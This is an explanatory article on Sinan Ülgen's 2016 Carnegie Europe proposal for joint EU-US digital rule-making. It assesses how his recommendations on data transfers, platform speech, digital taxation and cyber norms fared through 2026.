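# Sinan Ülgen on technology cooperation and conflict between the European Union and the United States

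## Who is Sinan Ülgen, and why did he want the United States and Europe to write digital rules together?

Sinan Ülgen is a Turkish policy analyst and former diplomat who proposed in 2016 that the United States and the European Union agree on digital rules and then offer them to the rest of the world. He studied computer science and economics at the University of Virginia, took a master's degree at the College of Europe in Bruges and joined the Turkish Foreign Service. According to Bruegel's profile *Sinan Ülgen*, he was posted to Brussels in 1992 and joined the team that negotiated Turkey's customs union with the EU. He left in 1996 for the embassy in Tripoli, the last diplomatic post listed in the Carnegie Endowment's biography *Sinan Ülgen*. He is now a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and chairs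 the Center for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies (EDAM), an independent think tank in Istanbul. He is also a founding partner of Istanbul Economics, a consulting firm that advises international companies on market entry and regulation. He knows trade rules as a negotiator and as an adviser to firms, and he uses trade as his model when he writes about the internet.

Ülgen (2016) set out the proposal most fully in *Governing Cyberspace*, a report that Carnegie Europe published on 18 January 2016. The report covers seven fields, from online privacy to cyberwar, and ends with a road map for joint American and European action.

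Carnegie Europe thanks Microsoft in the opening pages for supporting the publication. Microsoft was also Carnegie's partner for the launch event, held at the Microsoft Center in Brussels. The agenda in Carnegie Europe's *Digital Values* (2016) lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as one of two keynote speakers and the company's cybersecurity policy director as chair of the session on Ülgen's report. In December the two organisations held a second event, Carnegie Europe's *Looking Ahead* (2016), where Ülgen chaired a panel.

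The company had a stake in the subject. In his keynote, which Microsoft's *Too Important to Fail* (2016) summarises, Smith called for modernised laws on both sides of the Atlantic. He also called for a new version of Safe Harbor, the EU-US data transfer arrangement that the EU's top court had struck down three months earlier. Ülgen too recommended a new Safe Harbor, along with a joint code on government access to company data. He suggested basing the code on a 2013 campaign that Google and Microsoft had led.

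None of this proves that Microsoft shaped the text, and Carnegie states that the views are the author's own. Ülgen also criticised internet companies for exploiting gaps between tax systems and wanted NATO to take a more offensive posture online, positions that are hard to explain as a sponsor's wishes. His claims about data flows and government access to data deserve the closest checking, because Microsoft stood to gain in those areas.

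### The setting in early 2016

American companies led the internet economy. Ülgen picked out ten technology companies from *Forbes*'s 2015 ranking of the world's most valuable brands. Nine were American, the tenth was South Korea's Samsung, and none was European. The US government therefore had an economic interest in light regulation and low taxes for internet firms everywhere.

The EU's strength lay in privacy law. It treated data protection as a fundamental right and adopted a general data protection law in 1995. In December 2015 its institutions agreed on the successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States had about 20 national laws for particular sectors, such as health and credit records, and hundreds of state laws, but no general federal law. Quarrels between the two sides often arose because European authorities wanted to apply European rules to American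 companies.

In June 2013 the *Guardian* began to publish files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency. They revealed surveillance on a scale that few outsiders had suspected, including PRISM, a programme that involved many of the large internet companies. After allegations that American agencies had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany asked for the recall of the CIA's station chief in Berlin. Foreign customers grew wary of American cloud services. Ülgen cites estimates of US companies' losses between 2013 and 2016 that run from $22 billion to $180 billion, so the true figure is very uncertain.

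The United States and Europe were still cooperating. In September 2015 their negotiators concluded an agreement on exchanging data for law enforcement, with stronger safeguards and a right of legal redress. Ülgen also thought that the terrorist attacks in Paris that November might move European opinion closer to the American view of security. But when he proposed joint leadership, the two sides had been arguing for more than two years about whether the United States was spying on Europe.

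### The argument for joint leadership

Ülgen's argument starts from the problem that the world had few agreed rules for what states and companies may do online. No binding multilateral rules covered how data moves across borders, and governments had not settled whether a state may invoke its right of self-defence when another state launches a cyberattack on one of its banks. Ülgen compared the moment to the early nuclear age, when policy also lagged behind technology. He thought the digital case was worse in one respect, because digital weapons have no inherent barriers to proliferation and many governments and private groups already had them. Without common rules, each government writes its own, and companies may have to store data separately in each country or leave the smaller markets.

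Ülgen thought the United States and Europe should fill the gap because they had done so before. In trade, Western powers first made the rules and then held the system together, and their disagreements never threatened the rules. He added the example of climate change in *Cyberspace and the World Order* (2016), a short version of the argument that he published four days before the report. International climate rules, he argued, came about under European leadership but succeeded only once the United States backed them.

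Trade is the better precedent of the two, though an old one. Western governments wrote the main trade rules decades before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, whereas China had been circulating its own draft rules for cyberspace since 2011. The climate case partly weakens his argument, because the EU moved first and the United States followed late, so one partner could evidently start without the other.

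He also wrote that a joint approach to data flows "can easily become a global standard" because of the two blocs' weight in the digital economy. He gave no figure for that weight and did not explain why others would follow. The closest he came to an explanation was his hope that digital terms in TTIP, an EU-US trade treaty then under negotiation, would serve as a blueprint for a wider treaty on services.

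Joint rules depend on what Ülgen calls convergence, by which he means American and European policies coming close enough to support a joint position. He wrote that the two still diverged on privacy and national security, data transfers, the taxation of internet companies and the norms of cyberwar. He expected agreement to be easier on limiting sales of surveillance software to repressive governments, or on trade penalties for countries and firms that profit from economic espionage.

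Five months later, Ülgen refined the plan in *Better Rule Making for Cyberspace Will Require Bridging the Transatlantic Divide* (2016), an article for the magazine *E!Sharp*. He sorted subjects by the kind of negotiation they need. Internet governance and the taxation of e-commerce need global talks from the start, while rules on cybersecurity can develop from a network of bilateral deals. His example was the autumn 2015 agreement in which the American and Chinese presidents promised restraint online, including on economic espionage. Weeks later, the G20 group of large economies adopted a similar commitment.

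It is a good example of how a rule spreads, but an odd one for his case, because the United States made the original deal with its main rival and the EU had no part in it. Ülgen still held that global rule-making works best when the United States and Europe lead it together, and he blamed US surveillance for their failure to do so in cyberspace.

### Eighteen proposals, scored

Ülgen closed the report with a table of 18 proposals. He scored each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how likely the United States and the EU were to converge on it, and on how much global impact it would have if they did. The grid below rearranges the proposals by those scores, with an asterisk on the five he presented as priorities in his summary.

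| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | Support the Global Network Initiative, a coalition on companies' privacy and free-speech duties; strengthen Safe Harbor; empower the governments' committee at ICANN, which manages domain names; strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum; ban customs duties on electronic communications; seek freer e-commerce in the planned services treaty | Share more online data between governments; enlarge the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 29 states; penalise economic cyberespionage under WTO rules* | Set norms for exports of surveillance technology*; widen membership of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime |
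| **2** | none | none | Set norms for government access to data that companies hold*; create a new multilateral instrument against cybercrime*; let NATO develop stronger cyberdeterrence* |
| **1** | none | Bind intelligence agencies to data protection standards; limit the use of software flaws unknown to the developer ("zero-day exploits") | Free data flows through TTIP; make different privacy regimes work together |

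Ülgen gives eleven of the 18 proposals a 3 for likelihood, but six of those eleven get only a 1 for impact, so by his scoring much of what the two partners could readily agree on would change little. Only two proposals score 3 on both scales: the export norms for surveillance technology, and wider membership of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that gives countries a common basis for their criminal laws on cybercrime.

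All five priorities score at least 2 on both scales, but no proposal on data flows or e-commerce does. The data proposals are either unlikely or minor, and the e-commerce proposals are likely but minor. His priorities therefore exclude the commercial disputes that most visibly divided Americans and Europeans. They all concern surveillance, crime, espionage or defence.

The table is best read as one informed observer's sense of what was feasible in January 2016. Ülgen gives the source of the numbers as "Author's evaluation" and states no method, and some of them are hard to reconcile. The Budapest Convention has top marks on both scales but is not among the five priorities, while a new instrument against cybercrime is, despite its lower mark for likelihood. He also marked each field as a whole, and those marks do not follow from the marks for the proposals beneath them. E-commerce gets 2 for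 likelihood although both of its proposals get 3, and internet governance gets 2 for impact although both of its proposals get 1.

It also has no column for whether anyone else would agree. The WTO penalty for espionage scores 3 for likelihood, yet Ülgen points out a few pages earlier that changing WTO rules requires the consensus of all members. The Budapest Convention has grown from the 47 states he counted as having ratified it by early 2016 to 82, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). India, though, had already said publicly that it stayed out because its government thought the text did not sufficiently reflect the positions of developing countries.

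### Should these two powers lead?

Elena Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university, put the objection most directly in a commentary for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. She argued that states can look for solutions that benefit all of them if they regard cyberspace as a shared resource, like outer space, whereas an attempt by some states to strengthen their own leadership assumes a zero-sum contest and makes compromise harder. She also found the plan "rather fragile" because Snowden had revealed American spying on NATO allies. She preferred to build on the work of a UN group of governmental experts, which in July 2015 had recognised the need for a code of conduct for states.

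Russia had its own interest here. It had prompted the UN talks, and with China and two Central Asian states it had sponsored a draft code that liberal governments saw as a licence for censorship. Her point about compromise is still sound, and the US-China deal that Ülgen admired supports it. Ülgen also saw some value in the UN talks, and called the experts' 2015 report "an important consensus document".

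Ülgen described the non-Western positions in detail. China wanted an intergovernmental body under the UN to administer the internet, arguing that only the Chinese government may represent the Chinese people abroad. Russia saw the existing system as a tool of American and Western commercial and geopolitical interests. Much of the dispute was about ICANN, which managed the internet's domain names under a US government contract. ICANN uses a mixed model in which companies, user groups and technical experts sit alongside governments. India objected that developing countries have fewer staff and less money to take part in such forums, and in 2011 it proposed a UN committee of 50 states instead. Brazil also wanted more government control at first. Both countries later moved towards the mixed model, Brazil after the Snowden disclosures and India in 2015, under Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

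In 2012, China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and other countries proposed at a conference in Dubai to extend a binding UN telecommunications treaty to the internet. By Ülgen's account, 89 countries backed the proposals, including Mexico, South Korea and his own country, Turkey, while 55 resisted, including the United States and France. The proposals failed. Western governments evidently had enough weight to block a rule, but the conference doesn't show that they could have persuaded the majority to accept one of their own.

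Ülgen responded to the critics by proposing to reform the existing system and keep its mixed membership. The US government had announced in 2014 that it would give up its control of ICANN. Ülgen wanted governments to have a stronger advisory committee at ICANN and wanted money to bring participants from poorer countries to the Internet Governance Forum. In his plan, the EU would act as an "honest broker" with the developing world.

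This meets India's complaint about resources fairly well but offers little to China or Russia, which wanted governments to decide alone. Ülgen also gave its two concrete measures, the committee and the forum, his lowest mark for impact. The role of broker is awkward for the EU because it requires some distance from the United States, the partner it is supposed to lead with. He conceded more on cybersecurity. The United States and the EU had rejected the Chinese-led code, but he suggested that they reconsider and look for a narrower instrument against cybercrime.

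Russia and China called for a ban on developing and deploying cyberweapons, while Ülgen proposed a smaller accord on their use, which could put targets such as power grids and financial systems off limits. He thought Washington could best pursue it in bilateral talks, including with Beijing and Moscow. He also advised NATO to treat cyberspace as a theatre of operations and to debate using offensive capabilities, although China already accused the United States of militarising cyberspace. NATO declared cyberspace a domain of operations at its Warsaw summit in July 2016, and NATO (2023) acknowledged that this fed Russian and Chinese narratives of Western "militarisation". The alliance still conducts no offensive cyber operations itself and relies on its members' capabilities, according to Crowther (2026), in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. However, a senior NATO official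 cited in Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks* spoke in May 2026 of an "ongoing discussion" about how to deter attackers better.

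## What did he propose for the dispute over data transfers, and what happened?

Since 1995, EU law has let companies send personal data freely only to countries that protect it adequately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues an adequacy decision for each country that qualifies. By early 2016 eleven countries and territories had one, including Canada, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay. The United States did not, because its approach to privacy law differed too much from the European one.

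The Commission and the US Department of Commerce had got round this by negotiating the Safe Harbor principles, which mirrored the duties in EU law. Any American company that volunteered to follow them counted as an adequate recipient of data, even though the United States did not. More than 4,500 companies were using the arrangement by October 2015. Ülgen noted that it in effect bound American firms to European data protection rules.

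Safe Harbor did not bind the American government. Many of the large internet companies that had accepted its principles also took part in PRISM, the surveillance programme that Snowden disclosed. The Commission came to see Safe Harbor as "a conduit" for Europeans' data to US intelligence agencies. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice, the EU's top court, struck it down because it did not protect that data from American surveillance. Companies could still use contract clauses that the EU had approved, but many no longer knew whether their transfers were legal.

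### The case against keeping data at home

Ülgen worried at least as much about data localisation, a legal requirement to store data on servers inside a country. A company allowed to keep its data in one place can serve the whole world from there. If every government requires local servers, people in markets too small to cover the cost of them will lose the service. He also cited the argument that many scattered data centres with uneven standards are easier for hackers to attack than a few well-protected ones.

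He cited an estimate by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, that Russia's localisation law would cost the country $5.7 billion, or 0.27 percent of its GDP in 2015. The law had taken effect only that September, so the figure was a forecast.

Governments usually defend localisation as protection against foreign spying, and Ülgen's own report includes an example of why that might work. In November 2015 Microsoft, which sponsored the report, announced that it would store its European customers' data on the servers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications group, which would also act as trustee. The two companies believed that American officials who wanted the data would then have to ask the German authorities for it. Microsoft evidently thought some customers would value this.

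The protection in that plan came mostly from German control of the servers. Their location alone would have done little, as a later American law, the CLOUD Act, made clear. It requires companies under US jurisdiction to give federal law enforcement access to personal data even when they hold it abroad, as Burwell and Propp (2022) explain in *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in 2019 that the act could force companies to break either American or European law.

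Ülgen's objections are therefore strong against a rule that only fixes where the servers are, since such a rule is expensive and an American company could still have to hand over the data. They are weaker against a rule that European companies must hold the data, which would improve privacy but cost more, because there are few European companies to choose from. Three American firms held 65 percent of the EU cloud market in 2021 and EU-based firms less than 16 percent, according to figures in Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*. They describe an "increasingly sharp debate" over whether Europeans' data should stay exclusively inside the EU. In 2016 Ülgen had presented localisation as a practice of China and Russia, and he did not foresee how seriously the EU itself would consider it.

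### What he proposed

His most immediate recommendation was a new Safe Harbor. He endorsed better enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that polices companies' privacy promises. He also passed on a suggestion from the EU's data protection supervisor that European companies should be more liable for checking that their American partners kept those promises. He wrote that "a key consideration" would be whether the United States passed a law that let EU citizens go to court over misuse of their data. He scored the renewal 3 for likelihood and 1 for impact.

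He hoped for more from TTIP, the proposed EU-US trade treaty. The United States wanted the talks to cover data flows, but the EU refused, arguing that it had to finish its own legislation before it could genuinely negotiate. The Commission added that it would not negotiate data protection standards in TTIP at all. Ülgen thought this "categorical position" contradicted the purpose of the treaty, which both sides had advertised as a benchmark for twenty-first-century trade. He proposed that the EU adopt the GDPR first and then deal with data flows before the TTIP talks closed. He expected the new law to make the EU "more lenient" about transfers, but he still scored the idea only 1 for likelihood and 3 for impact.

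Such a deal would have been based on a principle that the TTIP negotiators called mutual equivalence, under which each side accepts the other's regulation as good enough even where the details differ. Ülgen explained that for data this would mean a common code of minimum requirements, and any other country that met them would count as a safe destination. The EU would no longer measure every other country against its own law.

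He suggested basing part of the code on the privacy framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China. That framework allows data to go to a company that guarantees strong protection, even if the laws of its country are weak. EU law also considers the country, including what its government may do with the data. Even a careful company cannot promise that its government will never demand the data. Safe Harbor had failed for this reason, and a code built on the APEC model would have had the same gap.

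Ülgen also made two more modest proposals. The first, which came from the German government, was to separate commercial data from personal data and relax the rules for commercial data. This would help a manufacturer that sends machine readings abroad, but would do little for a social network, whose data is almost all about people. The second was to align the certificates that companies use to show they can be trusted with data. The EU approves binding corporate rules, which are a multinational's internal privacy code. APEC had launched its Cross-Border Privacy Rules in 2012, and the European Parliament had proposed a data protection seal. If the requirements matched, companies could move data between the two regions more easily, and customers would receive similar protection in both.

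His joint code of conduct on government access to company data would have bound the governments themselves. He modeled it on a 2013 campaign by eight technology companies, which had asked for limits on what governments may collect, independent oversight, the right for companies to publish how many government demands they receive, and a framework for requests between countries. He added a promise by the United States and EU member states not to force companies to build back doors, hidden ways for the authorities to get at protected data.

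He saw some reason for optimism in two court rulings. In April 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled against compulsory data retention, and in May 2015 an American appeals court found the bulk collection of phone records illegal. But he recognised that the terrorist attacks in Paris that November had strengthened governments' demands for back doors.

The code came closer than his other proposals to addressing the cause of the transfer dispute, since the court had objected to what the US government could do with the data. But Ülgen put it in his chapter on privacy rather than in his plan for Safe Harbor. In December 2022 the EU and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration of shared principles on government access to data held by companies. The declaration resembles the code he proposed, but it is not binding.

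### Two more agreements

In June 2016, while negotiators were still working on a replacement for Safe Harbor, Ülgen thought renewal was likely. He predicted that an agreement would "eliminate current uncertainties" over transfers and help restore a cooperative dialogue on cyber policy. The Commission adopted the replacement, Privacy Shield, the following month.

The certainty ended after four years, when the European Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield as well in July 2020. In both cases, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. Both rulings followed complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

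Ülgen had therefore been right to stress redress as the weakness. Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act in February 2016, but it covers records shared for law enforcement and offers little redress against intelligence agencies. For surveillance cases, President Joe Biden created a Data Protection Review Court by executive order in October 2022. It is part of the US Justice Department rather than the judiciary. The Commission accepted it as sufficient and on 10 July 2023 issued a new adequacy decision for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026, fewer than had used Safe Harbor in 2015.

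Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) explains that he sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, a note by the law firm FKKS, it held that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior permission if judges can review the collection afterwards, and that the new review court provides that review.

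Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice of appeal, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent and that an executive order cannot establish a proper tribunal. He also objects that bulk collection needs no prior authorisation and that the president may secretly update the list of its permitted purposes.

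The argument about the executive order is the most awkward for the Commission. The General Court had reasoned that the legal form of the text does not matter as long as its safeguards are sufficient. But a president can rewrite an executive order without Congress, and could not do that with the statute Ülgen had asked for. Latombe was still waiting for the ruling on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

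### American oversight in 2026

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without restriction, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. The case arose when President Donald Trump dismissed a member of the FTC. Ülgen had wanted the FTC to enforce the new arrangement more strictly, and the European Commission had since based its 2023 decision partly on the agency's independence.

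Schrems's organisation, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in that decision. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published the same day, it argued that the EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection and that the framework had therefore "just collapsed". This goes too far, because the adequacy decision stays in force until the Commission withdraws it or the court annuls it. But regulators are concerned too, and in July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the framework. Its chair pointed out that, according to the 2023 decision, a president can remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

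At a conference in November, Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce replied that the FTC still had the power and the duty to hold companies to their promises. He said a complaint reaches the agency only after the company, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration have failed to settle it. At the same conference, Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not the government's access to data. Duball reported that the Commission had not finished its assessment and that Schrems had not yet filed the new case his lawyers were drafting.

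Klingvall's distinction is sound, since the court annulled both earlier arrangements because of surveillance. But it offers less reassurance than it seems to, because oversight of surveillance has weakened too. Trump also fired, without cause, two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews intelligence programmes. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, discusses the resulting court case, which was unresolved in mid-November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702, the law that permits warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, and of illegally concealing the misconduct. This is one critic's allegation, but it concerns the same powers that led the court to annul the earlier agreements,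 since Section 702 is also the law behind PRISM.

The certainty forecast in 2016 has not arrived in the decade since. Ülgen's scores have been more accurate. Negotiators have renewed the arrangement twice, which fits his 3 for likelihood. His 1 for impact also looks fair, because each version only brought American companies under European rules and set no new standard for others.

### Why the EU did not become more lenient

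The two sides never concluded TTIP. He was therefore right to give it a low mark for likelihood, but the high mark he gave it for impact remains untested. The EU-US trade deal of July 2025 did not make up for this, since it dealt with digital issues "in only limited ways", as Burwell and Propp put it.

His expectation that the GDPR would soften the EU's position was wrong. He had asked whether Brussels "can be persuaded to adopt a more flexible stance", as if this were mainly a choice for the Commission. But the right to data protection is in the EU treaties, and the court requires other countries to offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The same court would have reviewed a common code with a lower minimum. Ülgen could have foreseen this, since his report covers both the right and the judgment that ended Safe Harbor.

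The EU also set a global standard without an American partner. By 2022, Burwell and Propp could call the GDPR "the de facto international standard" for handling personal data, since large companies observed it and governments around the world had adopted it. This contradicts Ülgen's view that global rules work best under joint leadership. But Burwell and Propp share his fear of fragmentation. They warn that if every government made market access depend on following its own rules, the digital world would split into blocs, possibly with the EU and the United States on different sides.

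The EU is now reconsidering parts of the GDPR for its own reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. They also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

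Critics say the Commission's proposal would reduce privacy. According to *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, a study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the proposal would weaken employees' rights over their data. In mid-November, the member states and the European Parliament had yet to negotiate the changes.

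## What has he said about platforms, digital taxes and competition policy?

In the second chapter of his 2016 report, Ülgen argued that internet companies, which decide every day what people may say online, had strayed into work that normally belongs to the courts. He thought the world already had principles on free speech, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects expression through any medium, but he was concerned that the power to enforce them had moved from governments to companies such as Facebook, Twitter and Google.

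In his view, the companies used that power inconsistently. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all banned hate speech, but none explained in detail how it judged a particular post. YouTube called the decision "a delicate balancing act" but did not say which factors it weighed. Consistency was harder still because users were uploading more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute.

Governments also ask for removals, usually claiming that a post breaks their national law. Twitter received 1,003 such requests in the first half of 2015 and removed content in 42 percent of cases. Google received 3,523 in the second half of 2014. Outsiders could not tell whether Twitter refused the right requests, because the companies did not disclose their criteria.

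Some cooperation was less formal. Researchers estimated in March 2015 that at least 46,000 Twitter accounts had links to the Islamic State, and the company suspended about 10,000 in one day that April. From July, Europol, the EU's police agency, worked with social media companies to find such accounts, aiming to close new ones within two hours. That leaves little time for judicial review, though few people would object to closing such accounts.

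### American and European ideas of free speech

Ülgen traced the American position to the First Amendment and the court rulings that interpret it. Once personal information is public in the United States, the freedom to repeat it generally outweighs the wish to keep it private. American platforms bring these ideas of free speech to countries that prefer stricter limits.

European institutions give privacy almost the same weight as free expression. Ülgen's main example was the "right to be forgotten", which the European Court of Justice recognised in May 2014. It lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name if their privacy outweighs the public's interest in seeing them. Google received 100,000 requests in the first four months and approved more than half.

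Ülgen presented the ruling as a sign of how far apart the EU and the United States were. It also complicates his complaint about companies acting as judges, because a European court gave Google that role. People whose requests Google rejects can at least appeal to their national data protection authority, whereas Twitter and Facebook users had no such safeguard when the company deleted a post under its own rules.

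### Digital due process

His remedy was "digital due process", a standard procedure for government requests to remove content or hand over user data. He proposed it as part of the joint American and European code on government access to company data. He described it in one sentence, without saying who would check a request, how quickly a company must answer or where a user could appeal.

A standard procedure would help in a country such as Russia, where a law that took effect in February 2014 lets the authorities block websites without official explanation. A month later they blocked four opposition sites, including the politician Alexei Navalny's blog. A company that could insist on written reasons would have had firmer grounds to resist such a demand. But the procedure would not cover removals under a company's own rules, where Ülgen found the vagueness and inconsistency he complained about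 most.

The EU later regulated both removal orders from authorities and removals by platforms, without the United States. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, an authority that orders a removal must identify the content, cite the law it breaks and explain how to challenge the order. Platforms must publish clear rules, give users reasons for a removal and let them contest it. These requirements are close to what Ülgen wanted, and go further.

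The EU and the United States still disagree about regulating online speech. Burwell and Propp report that the Trump administration regards parts of the EU's effort to regulate illegal content and "systemic risks" on platforms as violations of free speech. Ülgen had given his proposals on online freedom his highest rating for likelihood, but they concerned repression in other countries, on which Americans and Europeans mostly agreed. He accurately described their disagreement about speech at home but did not include it in his plan.

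### Taxing a company that has no office

Ülgen's fifth chapter deals with electronic commerce, mainly how it is taxed. The difficulty comes from the principle that a country may tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a warehouse. *Rewiring Globalization* (Ülgen, Inan and colleagues, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment volume, dates the principle to 1924. Ülgen and Ceylan Inan, a political economist, wrote the volume's chapter that covers tax.

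Suppose a company sells €100 million of online advertising a year to businesses in one country and makes a €20 million profit. If it has an office there and the tax rate is 25 percent, it owes €5 million. If it runs the business entirely from a second country with a rate of 10 percent, it owes €2 million there and nothing where its customers are. If it can then move the profit to a country with no corporate tax, it may owe nothing anywhere.

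The "double Irish" arrangement worked in that last way. The United States based a company's tax residence on where it was incorporated, while Ireland based it on where the company was managed and controlled. Neither country therefore treated a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland but managed from Bermuda as resident. Eight of the biggest American technology companies added $69 billion to their offshore profits in a single year, according to an analysis Ülgen cited.

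Ülgen said bluntly that because Europe had few strong internet companies of its own, its governments had tried "to at least make a profit" from the American ones. That is probably part of the truth, but his own example suggests that France had a grievance against Luxembourg, a fellow EU member, as well as against Amazon. Amazon used to book its sales across the EU in Luxembourg and pay tax only there, until French pressure led it to open a local office that made sales to French customers taxable in France. Luxembourg stood to lose from this change.

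Ülgen wanted countries to agree on common rules for digital taxes. He backed the OECD's plan against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), which the G20 had requested and its leaders endorsed in November 2015. The plan included work on taxing internet companies in countries where they sell without being present. He warned that without common rules, states would adopt "individual and disparate measures" and people in some countries would lose access to online services.

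### National taxes and the OECD deal

The first half of that warning came true. By June 2026 more than a dozen countries had imposed digital services taxes, according to *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. These taxes apply to revenue, which avoids the problem of physical presence. In the example above, a 3 percent tax would bring the customers' country €3 million. But the company would owe the same €3 million even if its profit were only €2 million.

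Ülgen and Inan thought digital taxes responded to "legitimate grievances" but could lead to double taxation, retaliation and trade wars. They added that companies usually pass the cost on to consumers. This harm is more plausible than the loss of services Ülgen predicted in 2016, since a company has little reason to leave a large market over a 3 percent tax that its customers end up paying.

The alternative was the deal that 137 countries and territories reached through the OECD in October 2021. One half set a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million. The other half covered about 100 companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. The countries where their customers live would gain the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

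If a company has revenue of €40 billion and a profit of €8 billion, the first €4 billion of profit is exempt. A quarter of the remaining €4 billion, or €1 billion, is divided among countries according to sales. A country with 5 percent of the company's sales, or €2 billion, could tax €50 million of profit, which would raise €12.5 million at a rate of 25 percent. A 3 percent digital services tax on the same sales would raise €60 million if all of them were taxable.

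Countries had to give up their digital services taxes to join the deal, so it would have been a bad bargain for some of them. Ülgen and Inan report that this condition was one reason Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka rejected it. They also cite a complaint by the G24, a group of developing countries, that a share below 30 percent would produce no meaningful revenue for its members.

The G20 wanted the rules to take effect in 2023. The new taxing right missed that date, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Ülgen was right that a common framework was the way to avoid a patchwork of national taxes. But the American interest in low taxes on internet companies should have made him less hopeful that the United States would help lead.

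### The EU's own levy

In 2021 the European Commission held back the details of a planned digital levy so that countries could finish the OECD tax deal. In 2026 the EU returned to the idea as a way to pay for its 2028–2034 budget. Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually for next budget* (2026) reported in September that the levy might raise as much as €25 billion a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, reports that the budget plan of António Costa, president of the European Council, includes a 3 percent tax and that the technology lobby CCIA Europe urged leaders to reject it.

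At 3 percent, the EU would need about €830 billion of taxable sales a year to raise €25 billion, so the €25 billion estimate probably assumes a higher rate or a much broader tax. According to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), the draft would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million from digital services in the EU. European companies that met both thresholds would pay too, but most of the money would still come from American firms because they dominate the market.

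After a summit on 26 November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Like other EU tax laws, it still needs the consent of all 27 governments, which were divided a few days before the summit, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). Negotiations on the law itself are planned for 2027.

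The leaders were discussing the tax despite Trump's explicit threat on 26 June to impose a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He wrote that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", whether or not they were already in force. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, notes that the EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before.

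The threat may be hard to carry out. In February the US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and the law he used next allows tariffs for only 150 days, as Xinhua explains. But the threat alone damages the kind of cooperation Ülgen had in mind, because a government gains little from a joint agreement if its partner says it can override that agreement in a later dispute.

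### Customs duties and the World Trade Organization

Ülgen also wanted a permanent and binding ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. A country can charge duty on a film that arrives on a disc, but WTO members have agreed since 1998 not to charge it on the same film as a download. That agreement was temporary, and members kept renewing it. He hoped to make it permanent through the Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA), which a group of WTO members was then negotiating. The United States and the EU had supported fairer tax rules for developing countries through BEPS, and he suggested they could ask for more open digital trade in return.

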